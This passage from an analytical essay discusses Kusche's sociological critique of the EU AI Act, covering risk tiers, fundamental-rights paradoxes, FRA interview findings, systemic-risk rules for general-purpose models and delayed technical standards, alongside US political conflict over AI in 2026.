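Opponents of nuclear power had found their own experts, and took the experts' disagreement as proof that nobody could specify what might go wrong. Kusche wrote that a comparable conflict between decision-makers and those affected was "not in sight" for AI. She acknowledged that this might change, but saw reason to think it would not as long as people discussed AI in terms of risk.

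By late 2026 such a conflict was in sight in the United States. In October, AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. According to the law firm WilmerHale's November review, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. A household that blames its bill on a company's new data centre is in much the same position as the family near the power station. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. It has not become law, but in proposing it they rejected a possible harm outright, as opponents of nuclear power had, instead of asking experts to estimate it.

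AI still did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news outlet Transformer. The main campaign issues, jobs and electricity bills, were also not the ones Kusche had given most attention. They are easier to notice than a value choice inside a welfare program, and her expectation may still hold for such choices.

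Her observation was reasonable when she made it, around 2020, but the American case counts against her explanation. People who want to stop AI talk about its risks as readily as people who want to sell it, and talking about risk has not kept AI out of politics. She could answer that by risk she meant something experts calculate, while these campaigners mean harms they refuse to accept, however unlikely. She was also writing mainly about Germany and the European Union, and an American election cannot show whether Europeans will turn against AI as many Germans once turned against nuclear power.

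## Her critique of the EU AI Act

In *Possible harms of artificial intelligence and the EU AI act*, Kusche (2024) turned from the European Commission's White Paper to the law that resulted from it. She argued that the AI Act tries to regulate a kind of harm that nobody can assess without making political choices.

The journal received her article in August 2023 and published it online on 11 May 2024, two months before the final law appeared. She therefore cited a compromise text in which some provisions had different numbers. Its Title VIIIA is now Chapter V of the Act, Article 52a is now Article 51, and Article 67 is now Article 82. Articles 5 to 7, 9 to 14 and 16, which she also discussed, kept their numbers.

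### How the Act sorts AI

The Act sets stricter rules for AI the more harm a use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable: Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material, took effect in December 2026.
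- High: providers may sell these systems only if they meet special requirements.
- Limited: people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- Minimal: most AI systems belong here, and the Act adds no duties for them.

A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a surgical robot, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Before selling it, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements.

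Chapter V sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

### Documents and method

Kusche read the Commission's draft of April 2021, the Council's version of December 2022 and the European Parliament's of June 2023. She also used a leaked table, made public by a journalist in January 2024, that set the three versions beside the agreed text. She included the 2020 White Paper and the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group that the Commission had set up, because the 2021 draft referred to both.

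She looked for changes in what the documents treated as a risk, and was less interested in exact wording than a lawyer would be. She organised her reading by the temporal, factual and social dimensions she had used in her earlier work on risk.

Earlier laws on nuclear power and genetic engineering dealt with health, safety and the environment. The AI Act adds the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament added democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and the final text treats these as fundamental rights too. Kusche concluded that the Act presents every possible harm from AI as harm to a fundamental right, and that this leads to a paradox in each of the three dimensions.

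### Certain law, uncertain rights

For Luhmann, law keeps expectations stable even when somebody violates them. If an employer refuses a warehouse worker a promotion because of her religion, she can still insist that he had no right to, and a court should support her.

The Commission said in 2021 that its draft would provide legal certainty and ensure that AI respected existing fundamental rights. It treated those rights as a fixed standard, but it also justified the new law by warning that AI might violate them. Kusche found it paradoxical to base a promise of legal certainty on rights whose future the Commission considered uncertain.

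She qualified this point by noting that fundamental rights are principles rather than rules, and that no law has ever prevented all restrictions of them. A court accepts a restriction if it serves a legitimate purpose, no milder measure would do, and it is proportionate. Whether a company may film its warehouse therefore depends on the case. Under the Act, providers have to assess such harm in advance as a risk, which differs from weighing interests in court.

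A lawyer could reply that legislators often pass new laws to protect old rights from new threats. On this view, fundamental rights work as legal thresholds, and someone must act once a system may affect those rights. Under Article 27, for instance, a public authority must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before first using it. This answers the charge of contradiction, but a threshold is useful only if people can tell when a system has reached it.

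The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that many of them can't. It held 38 interviews in five countries with experts and with companies and authorities that develop or use AI. According to FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), none of these developers and users assessed the effects on fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical problems, or legal and business risks, and some also checked for bias. Nobody working in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. The interviews ended in early 2025, before the requirements applied, so they can't show how these organisations will behave once compliance is mandatory.

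### Values that decide what threatens values

In Luhmann's account, a value is a preference that a community regards as legitimate, such as equality or security. Values can't settle a concrete decision, because every decision involves more than one of them. A government that buys software to detect benefit fraud can justify the purchase as a careful use of public money. It need only give privacy less weight for the time being, not reject it. After an election, its successor can cite the neglect of privacy as a reason to drop the software.

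Kusche thought AI might interfere with this process. If it damaged the values themselves, a priority that politicians meant to be temporary could become permanent.

Regulators of older technologies such as nuclear reactors had tried to have experts estimate how likely an accident was and politicians then decide whether to accept the risk. The two tasks were never completely separate. In the 1990s the European Community and the United States argued at the World Trade Organization about how much scientific evidence was required to ban beef from cattle treated with hormones, because the organisation's rules did not allow the Europeans simply to put another value above free trade.

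The two tasks can't be separated, even in principle, when assessing AI's risks to fundamental rights. As with the ethics label's fairness rating, an expert must decide what equality requires before estimating how far a program endangers it. Kusche's second paradox is that whether a system is a risk to values depends on how someone ranks those values.

Kusche found every entry in Annex III plausible, but she could not find a rule from which legislators could have derived the list. A use is either listed or not, and nobody measures how much risk it poses. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses that pose at least as much risk as those already listed, but she found no method for comparing the risks.

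Article 7 lists factors for the Commission to consider, such as how far people depend on a system's output, whether they are in a weak position and how easily a mistake can be reversed. It doesn't specify how much each factor counts, so the Commission still has to make a judgement. It is also not clear what is wrong with a political list. In her 2023 chapter, Kusche objected to experts who hid political choices, but the members of Parliament and governments who negotiated Annex III made theirs fairly openly. She acknowledged that anyone can easily recognise the sorting as political. Her argument therefore weakens the claim that the Act measures risk more than it weakens the case for the list itself.

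The choices become harder to see when companies apply the list. Article 6(3), which negotiators added to the original draft, exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The provider makes this assessment itself. FRA found that people discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. It gave the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish where the person comes from. The provider might call this preparatory work, but an uncorrected mistake could lead to the person being refused asylum.

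One would expect such disagreement if the classification rests on value judgements, though some interviewees may not have known the new law well. The EU simplified the registration of exempted systems in 2026, but providers must still register them and document their reasons.

### The employee who has no decision to make

The Act's stated aims include promoting trustworthy AI. People who trust someone take a risk of their own, because they act as if the outcome they fear will not happen. Kusche saw the emphasis on trust as an attempt to bridge the gap between the people who make decisions about AI and the people those decisions affect.

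Under the 2019 guidelines, AI was trustworthy if it was lawful, ethical and robust, and the ethical principles were derived from fundamental rights. From this definition follows Kusche's third paradox, that people need a reason to trust AI because it may violate their rights, and the reason they are given is that trustworthy AI respects their rights. Someone who doubts that a system will respect her rights learns only that she could trust it if it did. Article 82 of the Act even provides for systems that meet all the requirements and still endanger people's rights.

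Kusche gave the example of an employee whom an AI system evaluates. If a company installed software to rate the packers in its warehouse, a packer who distrusted the software would still be rated unless she resigned. The company takes a risk by deciding to use the software, which exposes the packer to a danger she had no say in. If the software gave lower ratings to people who took time off to look after sick children, she might never find out why she didn't get a bonus. Kusche noted that most uses in Annex III involve relationships like this one, in which one side has little choice.

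The Act does give the packer some rights. According to the European Commission, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. If the system's output contributes to a decision with legal effects for her, she can also ask for an explanation, which she could use to challenge a dismissal. Her representatives could object to the software before the company starts using it. But these rights don't give her a say in whether the company uses it, and the employer's duty to inform her will not apply until December 2027.

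Independent inspection is a better answer to the charge of circularity. People trust a lift because an inspector has checked the cable they fear might break, and nobody considers this circular. An inspection of the rating software could give the packer a similar reason for trust. For most systems in Annex III, however, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and FRA points out that they don't have to publish all the results. Kusche doubted that national authorities could make up for this, since they depend mainly on information from providers. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents under Article 77 and sometimes have a system tested. Whether that is enough depends largely on their staff and money, and FRA warned that some may lack both.

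### Systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The later text's examples of systemic risk include the disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Kusche thought one could easily also describe these as harm to fundamental rights. In her view, the new term "systemic risk" mainly added the idea of scale, since harm to a whole society may be more than the sum of individual violations.

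Classifying a model as posing systemic risk under the Act still requires value judgements, because somebody has to decide when an effect on democracy is negative or a consequence serious. The Act makes the classification look technical by relying on benchmarks and computing power. A provider can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Kusche expected the value judgements to be made in codes of practice, which companies and civil-society groups would help to write. She thought this process might be more open than standard-setting but doubted that it would deal with conflicts between values systematically.

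Her objection is weaker for the gravest harms. The European Commission's examples are chemical and biological attacks, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. People with very different values can agree that these are harmful, even if they disagree about how much to spend on preventing them. They are much less likely to agree on which content is false or which political influence is improper.

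The code of practice appeared in July 2025, and providers' duties began on 2 August, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment that companies specify who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it easier to attribute a later harm to somebody's decision. The commitment requires only a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk" when companies weigh one harm against another.

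### Standards in late 2026

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, and the Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into technical standards. Companies don't have to use these standards, but if they do, authorities presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

Kusche took up an objection by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that standards bodies have no experience with fundamental rights. She expected these bodies to put some values above others without saying so. For example, a committee that sets an acceptable error rate for software that rates workers also decides how often they have to put up with unfair ratings. A later committee could in principle change the rate, but Kusche thought this might prove impossible in practice once the standard was established.

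The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the standards bodies' meetings had no minutes and no list of participants. The European Commission defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), calling transparency a key principle and part of a code of conduct that all participants must follow. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, suggests that the Commission's defence did not fully convince her.

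The finished standards may be easier to inspect. Euronews (2024) reported that in March 2024 the European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release. Readers can then question the values behind a standard, but may not be able to tell which alternatives the committee rejected.

CEN and CENELEC missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cited the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

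The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard under the Act, which covers quality management, or how a provider organises its procedures. The others are still in development, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Following the code of practice does not bring the same legal presumption of compliance as following a standard.

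Kusche had named standards and codes as the next subject for research. Her prediction about standards is still largely untested, because the standard on quality management is unlikely to involve the sharpest conflicts between values. The delay shows how much the Act depends on the standards committees. Parliament and the Council adopted the requirements in 2024, but two years later they thought it impractical to apply them without further technical detail.

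### Her verdict and its reception

Kusche accepted that the Act would have practical consequences, including new duties for companies and more work for courts and authorities. But she concluded that it "will not do what it claims to do", which is to create the conditions for trustworthy AI. Judges would still have to balance rights against each other, and politicians would still put some values first for a time. She expected negotiations between interests with very unequal power to settle the questions the Act left open.

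FRA was more hopeful. Several of its interviewees thought the Act would help them build better systems and compete on fair terms. FRA recommended clearer guidance, more research and testing, and a narrow reading of the exemption in Article 6(3). It treated the effects of AI on rights mostly as specified non-knowledge, a gap that research can close. Testing can show that a program rejects more women than men, but not how much privacy people should give up for faster benefit payments. Kusche was concerned with this second kind of question.

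Her verdict therefore seems too sweeping if it means that the Act will fail to prevent harm. Documentation, bias tests and human oversight may protect people even if nobody can rank their rights objectively. As Kusche pointed out, she studied only the law and related documents before the Act was in force, so she had no evidence about its effects. Her argument is stronger against the idea that a risk assessment can replace a political decision.

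An undated count on the article's web page lists 1,634 views and no citations. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also traced the main difficulties to the attempt to regulate risks to fundamental rights. They reached this view independently, having submitted their paper nine months before Kusche submitted hers.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the Act for not comparing risks with benefits, relying little on empirical evidence and using closed risk categories. Better evidence and more flexible categories could reduce these faults, but Kusche's objection would remain because someone would still have to decide which rights matter most.
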